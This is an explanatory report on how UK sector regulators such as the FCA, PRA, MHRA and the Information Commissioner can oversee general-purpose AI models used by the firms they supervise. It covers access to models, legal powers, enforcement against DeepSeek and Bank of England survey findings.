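# How sectoral regulators can oversee general-purpose AI models they cannot inspect

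## Who builds the models, who uses them and who regulates the users

A sector regulator is a public body that supervises one area of activity, such as finance, medicines, energy or communications. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat their customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers stay solvent. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates drugs and medical devices. Organisations in these sectors increasingly rely on general-purpose AI models, which one company trains for a wide range of tasks and other companies adapt to particular ones. Large language models, which produce text in response to text, are the best-known kind.

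A few companies train the most capable models. Most are headquartered in the United States or China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Sector regulators have authority over the bank or hospital that uses a model, sometimes over the company that sells the finished product, and seldom over the company that trained the model. Regulators have to judge whether an organisation is using a model responsibly when neither they nor the organisation can inspect it.

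### A bank's complaints assistant

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a bank receives several thousand complaints a month and buys software to help answer them. The software sorts each complaint by subject, drafts a reply and suggests whether the bank owes the customer money. An employee reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it.

The developer is the company that trained the underlying model. It knows what data went into training, how the model did in tests and where it tends to fail, but it knows almost nothing about the bank. It may see requests from the vendor's account, and the contract may require it to delete them unread.

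A cloud host, which is sometimes also the developer, runs the model on its own computers. The host can see traffic, outages and which version of the model is running.

The vendor builds the complaints product. It chooses the model, writes the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before each complaint), attaches the bank's policy documents and adds its own filters. It sees the model's inputs and outputs, but not the computation that connects them.

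The bank is the deployer, the regulated organisation that uses the product. It sees the complaints, the drafts, the changes its staff make and the replies from customers who are angrier than before. Unless its contract entitles it to this information, it may not know what the system prompt contains or which version of the model it is using at a given time. The customer receives a letter and may not know that software wrote the first draft.

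*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes nearly the same arrangement for a customer service chatbot, and notes that no party necessarily sees the whole chain. Real chains can be longer. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues gathered more than 13,000 public documents and used a language model to extract the business relationships they mention. In the resulting data, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, and ByteDance reaches OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. An IBM client could therefore depend on an OpenAI model without having a contract with OpenAI. About four in five of the relationships come from a single document, and private deals that leave no public trace, such as a bank's purchase of a complaints assistant, are missing.

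The chain for a hospital using a model on clinic notes looks much the same as for a bank using one on complaints, but the regulator enters it at a different point. *AI regulation in the UK*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that software with a medical purpose is very likely to count as a medical device, and must then meet the device regulations before it goes on the market. The MHRA therefore deals mainly with whoever makes the product, usually the vendor, whereas the FCA and the PRA deal with the bank.

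### What "inspect" covers

Inspecting a model means examining something other than its answers. The complaints assistant has six such things to inspect, and different companies hold them.

| Item | What it is here | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The numbers, often many billions, that training produces and that turn a complaint into a draft | Developer, and the host that runs the model |
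| Training data | The text the developer trained on, plus the examples and ratings that shaped the model's behaviour | Developer |
| Internal tests | Results on invented facts, bias or harmful advice, including results the developer never published | Developer; the vendor for tests of its own product |
| Logs | Records of complaints in, drafts out, times and versions | Split between bank, vendor, host and developer |
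| Safeguards | Training and filters that block certain requests or answers | Developer and vendor |
| System prompt | The standing instructions | Vendor; the developer may add its own |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access for auditors. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the weights and intermediate calculations, and so can attack the model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and retrain it to see what changes. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says includes training data, source code, documentation and logs. That paper treats it as separate from the other levels, because an auditor could have the weights without this material, or the material without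 the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) would add full internal test reports with transcripts and the developer's own analysis of how well its safeguards work, but only as an experimental top tier of access.

Even specialist evaluators often have only black-box access to a model, and that access depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The bank has even less access. It cannot query the model directly, because everything it sends first passes through the vendor's prompt and filters. When the bank tests the assistant, it is therefore testing the model, prompt and filters together, as they were on that day.

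Some items in the table are easier to obtain than others. The weights and training data are held by a company that has few obligations to a British regulator. The system prompt and many of the logs are held by the bank's direct vendor, and the bank can ask for them in its contract. A regulator that assumes it can't inspect any of these items will miss the ones it could obtain through the bank.

Full inspection would give regulators more evidence about how a model tends to behave, but it may still not reveal why one customer's complaint failed. A model's weights cannot be read as a set of rules, as a lending policy can. Asking the model for its reasons does not help much either. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a language model will give a plausible explanation that need not reflect how it reached its answer.

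### Three gaps in knowledge

Suppose the developer tightens a safeguard so that the model responds more cautiously to any mention of suicide. Some people who complain to banks are deep in debt, and a few of them mention suicide in their letters. The model now responds to those letters with a helpline number instead of a draft, so the vendor's software inserts a standard holding reply, even though these customers most need a person to read their letter. Bank staff notice slightly more holding replies than usual but think little of it.

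The developer knows that it changed the safeguard. The vendor knows about the holding reply. The bank has the letters. Nobody has the explanation.

One problem is that the deployer knows less about the model than the developer does. Reed and colleagues, who call the vendor the "deployer" and the regulated firm the "user", give three reasons why a firm may be unaware of risks that its suppliers created. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, it may not know of the risk itself, or the risk may come from how several components interact and appear only once the firm uses the system. Better disclosure fixes the first problem but does little for the other two. The suicide-safeguard case is an example of the third.

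The developer knows less than the deployer about how the model is used. This gap gets less attention, and developers can't close it by disclosing more. Reed and colleagues observe that a developer can document the known biases in its training data but probably can't predict how the risks differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. Information has to pass from deployers to developers as well as the other way, and a bank that never reports its odd holding replies to the vendor contributes to the gap.

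The regulator knows less about the model than the developer or the bank does. Most of what it learns comes through the bank, which is itself poorly informed. The bank also has a reason not to monitor the model closely, because monitoring produces detailed evidence of its own failures and a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance. Reed and colleagues therefore expect firms to prefer ignorance when they would learn of a problem too late to prevent harm but early enough to be blamed for it.

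These gaps matter because regulators usually hold the firm they supervise responsible, assuming it can foresee and control the risks of its business. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), objected that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to spot the risks. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm mainly responsible but give its suppliers a share of the responsibility based on their knowledge and control. Microsoft, one of those suppliers, funded their work, though the conclusion doesn't obviously favour it. Making the developer solely responsible would also be a mistake, since the developer can't see the complaints.

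### What regulators have not faced before

Firms were using products they could not inspect long before general-purpose AI models. Credit reference agencies sell scores to lenders without disclosing the formula, and off-the-shelf accounting software is also closed to its buyers. Regulators have coped because such products are easy to check from outside. A lender can record its borrowers' scores, wait two years and count who repaid. Accounting software should produce the same totals each time it is given the same entries.

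The complaints assistant's output is open-ended, so no single later event, like a missed repayment, shows whether it was right or wrong. A draft letter can misstate the deadline for going to the ombudsman, promise a refund the bank never agreed to, or be accurate but cruel. Reed and colleagues argue that because the precise responses of generative AI are unpredictable and irreproducible, one breach by an AI agent reveals little about the next. That goes a bit far as a general rule. Any one draft may be hard to reproduce, but the error rate over a few thousand test complaints can still be informative.

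However, such a measurement goes out of date, because the developer can update the model, the host can retire a version and the vendor can rewrite the prompt, all without the bank doing anything.

The same model may draft complaint replies for a bank, summarise notes for a hospital and answer billing questions for an energy supplier. The UK Government said in its 2023 white paper on AI regulation that a defect in such a model could quickly affect every product built on it, yet large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. Each regulator sees only the failures in its own sector, so if a shared defect causes a small cluster of odd results in each, none of the regulators may think it significant.

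Supply is also concentrated in a few companies. Cen and colleagues counted the supply links between organisations in their data. Google had 426, Microsoft 331 and OpenAI 311, while DeepSeek, in fourteenth place, had 67. Some of this concentration comes from their method, because they started their searches from 36 large model providers and coverage is densest around those companies. A handful of agencies already dominate British credit scoring, but they serve mainly lenders and need the FCA's authorisation to operate. They are therefore inside the regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary around the activities and firms that a regulator supervises, whereas a company that only trains general-purpose models is outside it.

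### The law in the UK, the EU and the United States

The UK has no general AI law. In 2023, the Conservative government published a white paper that set out five principles for AI. AI systems should be safe and withstand faults and attacks. Their makers and users should be suitably open about how they work and when they are in use. The systems should treat people fairly, and it should be clear who is accountable for them. People harmed by an AI decision should, where appropriate, be able to contest it and seek redress.

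Existing regulators were to apply the principles within their own remits, using the powers they already had. The principles had no statutory force. The government expected to introduce a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to them once Parliament had time, but *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024) still described them as voluntary and left how to consider them to regulators' discretion.

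For the bank, the principles mostly correspond to rules it already had to follow. *The AI Revolution* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes how the FCA matched each principle to its existing rulebook. Contestability and redress is covered by the ordinary rules on handling complaints, and accountability is covered by rules that include the regime making named senior managers answerable for their part of the business. Other regulators have published similar AI strategies.

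The Labour government that took office in 2024 has neither formally endorsed nor replaced the white paper, and Latham & Watkins judge that its policy broadly follows the same course. Bird & Bird see the emphasis shifting from regulators enforcing rules on AI to promoting its use. They add that models that span every sector are less of an issue for regulators whose role is mainly promotional, which may be true for the regulators but does little to help the customer who received the holding reply.

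Parliament's human rights committee complained in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026) that UK law applies to AI mainly when it is deployed and that regulators have no power to test systems before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November 2026 that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is not a regulator and relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), had written to that committee in September that the government was still considering the full range of interventions. On 30 November the prime minister called for an international agreement on human control of AI and created a Cabinet committee on the subject, but the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), contains no general AI bill.

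The EU's AI Act places duties on the developer directly. Developers of general-purpose models must document training and testing and pass information to the companies that build on them, though *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) finds that those companies get only a high-level account. The Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, whose deployers must keep logs, maintain competent human oversight and suspend use when they have reason to suspect a risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes judging a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance, but not drafting replies to complaints. The high-risk duties are not yet in force, because an amendment of July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026).

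The United States has no general federal AI statute. Federal agencies apply the mandates they already have, with banking supervisors covering banks and the Food and Drug Administration covering medical devices. States regulate insurers and have begun to pass their own AI laws. California passed one in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill whose full title includes independent evaluation and reporting. The rules for an American bank with the same complaints assistant depend on which agency supervises it and which states its customers live in.

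## What a sector regulator has the power to demand

Suppose the FCA hears that a bank's complaints assistant has been sending holding replies to customers who mention suicide. It can order the bank to explain, but it can't automatically order the model's developer to do the same, because its powers come from statutes that specify which companies they cover. The FCA therefore has to work out which companies it can question before it asks about the model.

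### Four legal hooks

| UK regulator | What brings a company within reach | A developer that sells only a general-purpose model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FCA and PRA | Carrying on a regulated activity, such as lending | Outside |
| MHRA | Marketing a product with a medical purpose | Outside, unless it makes medical claims |
| Information Commissioner | Using personal data | Often inside, but only for the personal data |
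| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Running a certain type of online service | Outside for the model, sometimes inside for its own chatbot |

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes it a crime to carry on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption. Regulated activities include accepting deposits, lending to consumers and advising on investments. A developer that rents its model to a complaints vendor does none of these. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA also treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, though a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it.

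The FCA's view is that chatbot users are not receiving regulated advice. The solicitor Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this view "deserves serious scrutiny". A chatbot will often give an opinion on whether to sell a particular share, which is close to what a licensed adviser does. But even if Fatchett is right, the FCA would gain power over companies that run chatbots for the public and would still have none over the model inside the bank's complaints software.

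The MHRA's jurisdiction over medical devices depends on a product's intended purpose, meaning the use that the manufacturer states in its labelling, instructions and advertising. A vendor that sells software to spot sepsis in clinic notes has stated a medical purpose, so the MHRA can demand its technical file, but the developer of the underlying model has not stated one. The way a company describes its product therefore largely determines whether the MHRA has jurisdiction over the company. The hospital that buys the software answers mainly to a different regulator, in England the Care Quality Commission.

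Data protection law covers every sector. It applies to any organisation that decides how to use personal data, and to any supplier that handles the data on its behalf. In the complaints case it probably covers the bank, the vendor, the host and the developer, since the letters pass through all their systems. It can also apply to companies abroad. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that UK data law covered Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs from the web to build a face-search tool for foreign police forces.

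The Information Commissioner can ask what happened to the customers' letters and whether anyone assessed the privacy risks, but has little authority over whether a reply gave the right deadline for going to the ombudsman. In practice, the Commissioner has also pursued deployers. After Snap added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to Snapchat, the Commissioner sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice in October 2023 for assessing the privacy risks poorly. The Commissioner closed the case in 2024 after Snap produced a better assessment.

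Ofcom's powers under the Online Safety Act 2023 depend on the type of service. As passed, the Act covers services where users share content with each other, search engines and pornography sites. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, but one that only talks to one user at a time may escape the Act. In February 2026 the government said it would close that gap by extending the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That plan concerns services the public uses, and would not obviously cover a model that a bank uses to draft its letters.

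A developer can therefore be subject to two of these regimes but not the other two, even for the same model. The regulators that can reach the developer most easily are not the ones responsible for the bank or the sepsis software.

### Four routes to information

The simplest route is to ask the deployer. Under section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, the FCA can require an authorised firm to hand over information and documents. It could ask the bank for three months of holding replies, its contract with the vendor and any record of which model version was running. The power also covers companies connected to the firm, such as others in its group, but not ordinary suppliers. If the bank never obtained the system prompt, a demand will at best make it ask the vendor for a copy.

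Section 166 goes further by letting the FCA or the PRA commission a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy or consulting firm, and make the bank pay for it. Anyone who provides services to the bank on the matter under review must give the skilled person reasonable help, and the regulator can seek an injunction if they refuse. This duty applies to the vendor even though it has no FCA licence. It may not apply to the developer, whose customer is the vendor and not the bank. An injunction from an English court is also harder to enforce against a company in California or Hangzhou.

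A section 166 review suits the holding-reply problem. The skilled person could compare the vendor's change log with the dates on the letters, then rerun old complaints through the assistant. That might show that the change came from the model, but not what the developer had altered.

A third way for regulators to gain rights over companies they do not supervise is to make the firms they do supervise negotiate those rights in their contracts. When a bank outsources an important function, FCA and PRA rules require it to secure access for itself, its auditors and its regulators to the supplier's relevant data and premises. The PRA expects the same rights to extend to important subcontractors. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has similar requirements for financial firms.

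These rights are weaker than they look. They apply only if the function is important enough, and a bank could plausibly classify a tool that only drafts letters as minor. They were designed for data centres and payroll processors, where an auditor can walk around the building and look at the records. "Data relating to the outsourced work" would include the logs of the bank's complaints, but a developer will say the phrase doesn't cover the weights or the training data, because those are used for every customer. A vendor also can't pass on rights it didn't get from the developer.

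The most direct approach is to examine the supplier. American bank regulators have a power to do this that their British counterparts mostly lack. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank contracts out certain services, its federal regulator can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The Act lists cheque sorting, bookkeeping, statistical work and "similar functions". Drafting replies to complaints may count as a similar function. It is less clear that examiners could follow the work past the vendor to the developer, since Congress wrote the Act for companies that ran a bank's back office, not for those companies' suppliers. In the UK, regulators can directly oversee only the suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical third parties.

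The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which regulates American credit unions (member-owned lenders), had temporary power to examine their technology suppliers while institutions prepared their computers for the year 2000. It lost that power at the end of 2001. In 2015, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that Congress consider restoring it. Congress had not done so by February 2025, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the NCUA lacked tools it needed to oversee AI.

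The gap matters more for small institutions. Credit unions and smaller banks seldom build AI models and rely on outside vendors, a GAO director said in a podcast quoted by MeriTalk. In November 2026 the NCUA and three bank regulators were seeking comments until 16 December on new guidance about managing suppliers, according to Newsroom America. The guidance may improve what a credit union asks its vendor, but only Congress can give the NCUA the missing power.

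### The Mills Review

The UK's fullest official discussion of whether the FCA needs more reach is the regulator's own *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published on 6 July 2026. The FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, how AI could change retail finance by 2030. Mills drew on submissions from firms, consumer groups and technology companies, and on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. The first of the review's seven recommendations was to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter".

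According to the law firm Freshfields' briefing *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), the Mills review found that regulating by activity still works broadly well, since an activity is regulated whatever technology performs it. But a general-purpose chatbot can influence what people buy without clearly performing any regulated activity. Regulated firms complained that they can't offer personalised support that unregulated chatbots offer freely. Mills recommended that within three to six months the FCA start a review of how people use these models for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm might follow, but did not propose expanding the perimeter immediately.

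Part of the argument is about redress. A customer who gets bad advice from a regulated adviser can seek compensation, but responsibility is much less clear when the advice comes from a chatbot, according to The Next Web's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*. Only 40% of respondents to the survey for the review recognised that they would have no formal route to redress after using a general-purpose tool for investment options. EconoTimes reports that in a smaller FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated.

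For the longer term, Mills suggested that the FCA consider asking the government for stronger powers under three existing laws. Freshfields list them:

- The critical third parties regime, which for now deals only with risks to the whole financial system.
- The Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can name an activity and the FCA can write rules for it without having to license everyone who does it.
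- The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose direct enforcement powers Mills would extend to the FCA and other sector regulators.

The Designated Activities Regime looks the most promising for overseeing models that regulators cannot inspect. In principle, the Treasury could designate the supply of AI models to authorised firms, and the FCA could then require suppliers to answer questions and report changes. This would burden suppliers much less than a full licence. The Treasury would need to define the activity carefully, or the regime would also cover suppliers of simple tools such as spam filters.

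The FCA has sent mixed signals about whether it wants more power. Before the review came out, Mills told the Financial Times that the regulator would need greater authority, and called on the government to examine whether large language models should come under the FCA's rules (PYMNTS, *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*, 2026). In early September, members of the House of Lords pressed the FCA on whether ChatGPT should be within its remit (Hughes, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, 2026). A week later, the FCA was still considering whether to hold a perimeter review (Hughes, *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution*, 2026).

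On 19 October the FCA said it was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. EconoTimes' report doesn't identify the seventh, so it is unclear whether the six include the perimeter review. Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate changing the law on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

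Mills's six months end on 6 January 2027. The FCA can rewrite its guidance on where the regulatory perimeter lies, but only the Treasury and Parliament can change the perimeter itself. Unless the FCA asks them to, it will have to keep overseeing models through the firms that use them.

### What the FCA expects of companies outside the perimeter

AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, make the boundary harder to maintain. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, sets out its expectations for them and is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as regulated firms.

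The FCA's main message to technology providers is to look at what their agents do. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that calling a business a technology provider doesn't exempt it from authorisation. Activities that may need it include payment services, credit broking, financial advice and financial promotions. According to Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, a provider usually needs authorisation once its agent goes beyond giving information and starts to act, for example by moving money or arranging a loan. Some products will need authorisation at launch and others may need it later, so a provider has to keep reviewing the question.

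Suppose a company runs a personal agent that moves a customer's savings between banks to get the best interest rate. The company is probably providing a payment service and needs the FCA's permission, even if it describes itself as a software company. If the complaints vendor upgraded its product to pay small refunds automatically on the bank's instructions, its agent would also move money, but the bank would be providing the service. The vendor would be closer to the case Buckingham Capital Consulting describes, in which an AI business supplies technology to a regulated institution, provides no payment service itself and can stay outside payment regulation.

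The FCA also wants AI providers to give "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about the limits of the financial information their models produce. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, had already asked for these in an October speech. According to Albu, the November expectations add that operational safeguards should support the disclaimers. The FCA can only request this of a developer outside the perimeter. It can act against a company that provides regulated services without permission, but it has no obvious way to punish one that only omits a disclaimer. The expectations also don't require such a developer to tell the FCA or the bank anything about its model.

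Regulated firms face firmer demands. They remain responsible for AI they buy, and the FCA expects them to show they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs. They should also decide whether to accept payments ordered by a customer's agent, and who bears the loss if the agent makes a mistake. A bank may know nothing about the agent's model, since the customer chose it.

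### When the information doesn't come

A company can refuse outright, as the American message board 4chan did. Ofcom sent it a legally binding request for its assessment of illegal content, got no answer, and in October 2025 fined it £20,000 plus a daily penalty. 4chan had no British business to lose, and its lawyers said it would not pay. It had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

A bank does have such a business, which makes it the easier target. More often, though, the bank will cooperate but have nothing to hand over, because its vendor has refused, or has asked the developer and received only a link to a marketing page. The regulator then has several options, which differ mostly in how much of the tool the bank can keep using.

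The FCA's mildest option is to let the bank keep the assistant on condition that an employee reads every letter the software has answered with a holding reply. It could instead let the assistant handle complaints about lost cards but not complaints about debt, or make the bank suspend it until the vendor explains what changed. The FCA can take any of these steps using its power to impose requirements on authorised firms, so it needs no authority over the developer. It can make the requirements take effect at once if it thinks that necessary, and the bank can challenge them before the Upper Tribunal.

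The MHRA can suspend the supply of a medical device, but much of the pressure on manufacturers comes before the device is sold. They have to assemble evidence of its safety and performance, and for higher-risk devices an outside body has to check that evidence. A manufacturer that can't get what it needs from the AI model's developer has to find other evidence or keep the device off the market.

A regulator can also treat the missing evidence as the deployer's own failure. Data protection law is almost explicit about this, because it requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. In financial regulation, the Consumer Duty has a similar effect. This FCA rule requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor those outcomes, so a bank that can't tell how its assistant treats people in debt may be in breach even if nobody can prove that a customer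 was harmed. The Mills Review, as quoted by Freshfields, took a similar view of records: however helpful an AI system's answer is, someone must be able to reconstruct "the basis" for it afterwards.

"The basis" could mean the complaint, the system prompt, the policy documents and the model version, all of which a bank can keep. It could also mean the computation inside the model, which no bank, and probably no developer, can reconstruct.

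### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The best-known case of a regulator acting when answers were missing involves Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. On 28 January 2025 it wrote to the two companies behind the chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It asked what personal data they collected and from where, what they used it for, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked about the data used to train the model. It gave the companies 20 days to reply.

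The companies replied quickly that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect, and opened an investigation. It had not inspected the model and did not need to, because the companies had not given usable answers to basic questions about a service Italians were using.

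The order's practical effect is harder to judge. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores before the Garante issued it. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so anyone could run the model on their own computers, and American cloud companies were soon offering it. The order covered what the two companies did with Italians' data, so it did not apply to an Italian insurer using a copy of the same model on an American company's servers.

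DeepSeek later dealt with another Italian regulator. In June 2025 the competition and consumer authority opened a case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. In January 2026 the authority announced that it had closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings. This is some evidence that a developer that denies a country's jurisdiction may change its mind, although it is unclear whether the earlier order had much influence. The improved warnings also leave the Garante's questions about data unresolved.

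South Korea's privacy regulator achieved more in less time. In February 2025 it had new downloads of the app suspended. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and changed its privacy policy. The app returned in late April. DeepSeek's willingness to talk probably explains the difference better than the severity of either measure does.

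### Who should bear the burden of proof

The obvious objection to these powers is that they take useful tools away from people because of paperwork. Italy provides some evidence on this. In spring 2023 the Garante made a similar order against OpenAI, which withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks and restored it after adding privacy information and age checks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the work of software developers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the withdrawal and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time.

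So the loss was real but brief, perhaps because people evaded the block. A bank can't evade an FCA suspension of its complaints assistant, so several thousand letters a month would go back to human staff, and some customers would wait longer for their money. A regulator that counts only the harm the assistant might do will overlook these effects.

The other worry is fairness to lenders. The consultancy Jaywing objects that the Mills Review leaves them liable for third-party AI that they can't fully audit or control, while the FCA can't regulate the companies that train the models. Suspending a bank's tool also does little to punish the developer if the bank is one of its millions of customers.

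Even so, the case for placing the burden on the deployer is fairly strong. The bank chose the product, profits from it, and can refuse to sign a contract that gives it no information, whereas the customer can do none of these things. Firms already have reasons to prefer ignorance, and a regulator would add another if it counted missing evidence in the bank's favour, because the bank's best strategy would then be to buy from the most secretive supplier and ask no questions.

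A regulator should demand only the evidence that a deployer could reasonably obtain. A bank that deploys an AI assistant can get the system prompt by contract, keep its own logs and test the assistant on old complaints, and it has no good excuse not to. It can't get the training data, and requiring it to would amount to a ban on nearly every commercial model. Where only the developer holds the evidence, the regulator can ask for a substitute, such as more testing or closer human review, and reserve suspension for uses where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse.

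A large bank may be able to negotiate for a developer's test results, but a credit union with forty staff will get the standard terms. A strict rule requiring firms to obtain those results could therefore leave the best tools to the biggest firms. If thirty firms lack the same document from the same developer, it makes more sense for the regulator to request it once for all of them. Even a developer with no legal duty to the regulator might provide it if thirty customers need it. To make such a request, the regulator has to know that the firms use the same model.

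## Finding out which models regulated firms depend on

A regulator that wants to know which firms share a model has to get most of that information from the firms. It can send them a questionnaire, collect their supplier registers, ask for their internal lists of models, or wait for them to report a problem. The bank with the complaints assistant could comply honestly with all of these and never mention the developer's model, because it bought a complaints product and may not know which model the product runs on.

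The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (October 2022) reported that some firms were unsure what the underlying model was because a third party had built it, according to a passage quoted by The Stack. In the survey for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms named "embedded or 'hidden' models" among the risks they expected to grow most.

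### The October 2026 survey

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed firms about AI four times since 2019 and published the latest results on 26 October 2026 in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). Taking part was voluntary, and firms had until 31 July to respond (Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The firms described their own systems and rated their own knowledge of them.

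The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not about the whole sector. This limitation dates from the first survey. According to Connolly's *Bank of England finds two-thirds of industry using machine learning*, that survey went to almost 300 firms and drew 106 responses, which its organisers said were unlikely to be statistically representative. Respondents are also probably better organised than average, because the questionnaire is easier for a firm that has a good list of its AI systems than for one that has lost track of them.

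Estimates of AI use depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) cites a government survey in which 21% of finance and real estate firms used AI, compared with 86% of respondents to the regulators' survey. Both figures may be right, since the government's category includes estate agents and presumably many small businesses.

The table combines figures from DIGIT, the 2024 report and Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Firms rate a system as high-materiality if its failure would matter greatly to them or their customers.

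| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems that third parties supply | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Share of AI systems that firms rate high-materiality | – | 16% | 7% |
| Share of high-materiality systems that third parties supply | – | 35% | 53% |

The regulators warn that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit comparisons between years. The 2024 survey had 118 respondents, 50 of them UK banks. The percentages of systems also depend heavily on a few large firms. Wraight reports that ten firms accounted for 43% of all systems in the 2026 survey, while almost half of firms had ten systems or fewer. If one large bank started counting each of its coding tools separately, the totals could change noticeably even if no firm had bought anything new.

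Even with these cautions, the figures suggest that firms now rely on suppliers for a larger part of their important work. Of every 1,000 systems in 2026, third parties supply 390 and firms build 610. Firms rate 70 of the 1,000 as high-materiality, of which about 37 are bought and 33 built in-house. That is about 9.5% of the bought systems and 5.4% of the in-house ones. In 2024 the two rates were nearly the same. One possible explanation is that firms have built many minor tools for themselves. Operations and IT now account for about 31% of systems, up from 22%, and generative AI, which produces text, images or code, accounts for 56%.

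Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% said they relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. The 24% figure may be too high, because firms rated their own knowledge.

Some 54% of firms had difficulty applying the principles of model risk management (the routines by which a firm lists, approves, checks and limits its models) to vendors' models, and 49% had difficulty overseeing systems that third parties provide or influence. Limited transparency was a major constraint on buying AI for 34%, behind security and resilience concerns at 40%. Although 94% of firms that completed the full survey had a firm-wide AI policy, only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews, according to DIGIT.

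The Bank of England also asked what happens when a vendor updates a high-materiality system. About a quarter of the 48 firms that answered usually let the update take effect automatically. That is only about a dozen firms, too few to support an estimate for the sector, but it is worrying because these are the systems that the firms themselves consider most important.

Many respondents have or want something close to the complaints assistant. About 80% of firms in the full survey had deployed AI agents, though only 2% had any with broad autonomy. Sixteen per cent used agents for automated communications with customers, or 34% if deployments planned for the next year are included.

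The 2024 survey is more informative about which models firms use than the headline figures from 2026. Firms were asked to name their top three model suppliers, and three companies accounted for 44% of all the names, up from 18% in 2022. Firms may depend on these companies more than the 44% suggests, because a bank whose complaints vendor rents a model from one of them might list only the vendor.

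### Forty-one contracts without a tested exit

The survey also covered cloud and computing providers, and the answers show how a regulator can narrow a list of suppliers to the relationships that may pose a problem. Respondents described 169 relationships with these providers, according to the Bank of England. They considered 37% of them, or about 63, both critical and hard to replace, and had a tested exit plan for 35% of those 63, or about 22. That leaves about 41 critical, hard-to-replace relationships without a tested exit plan.

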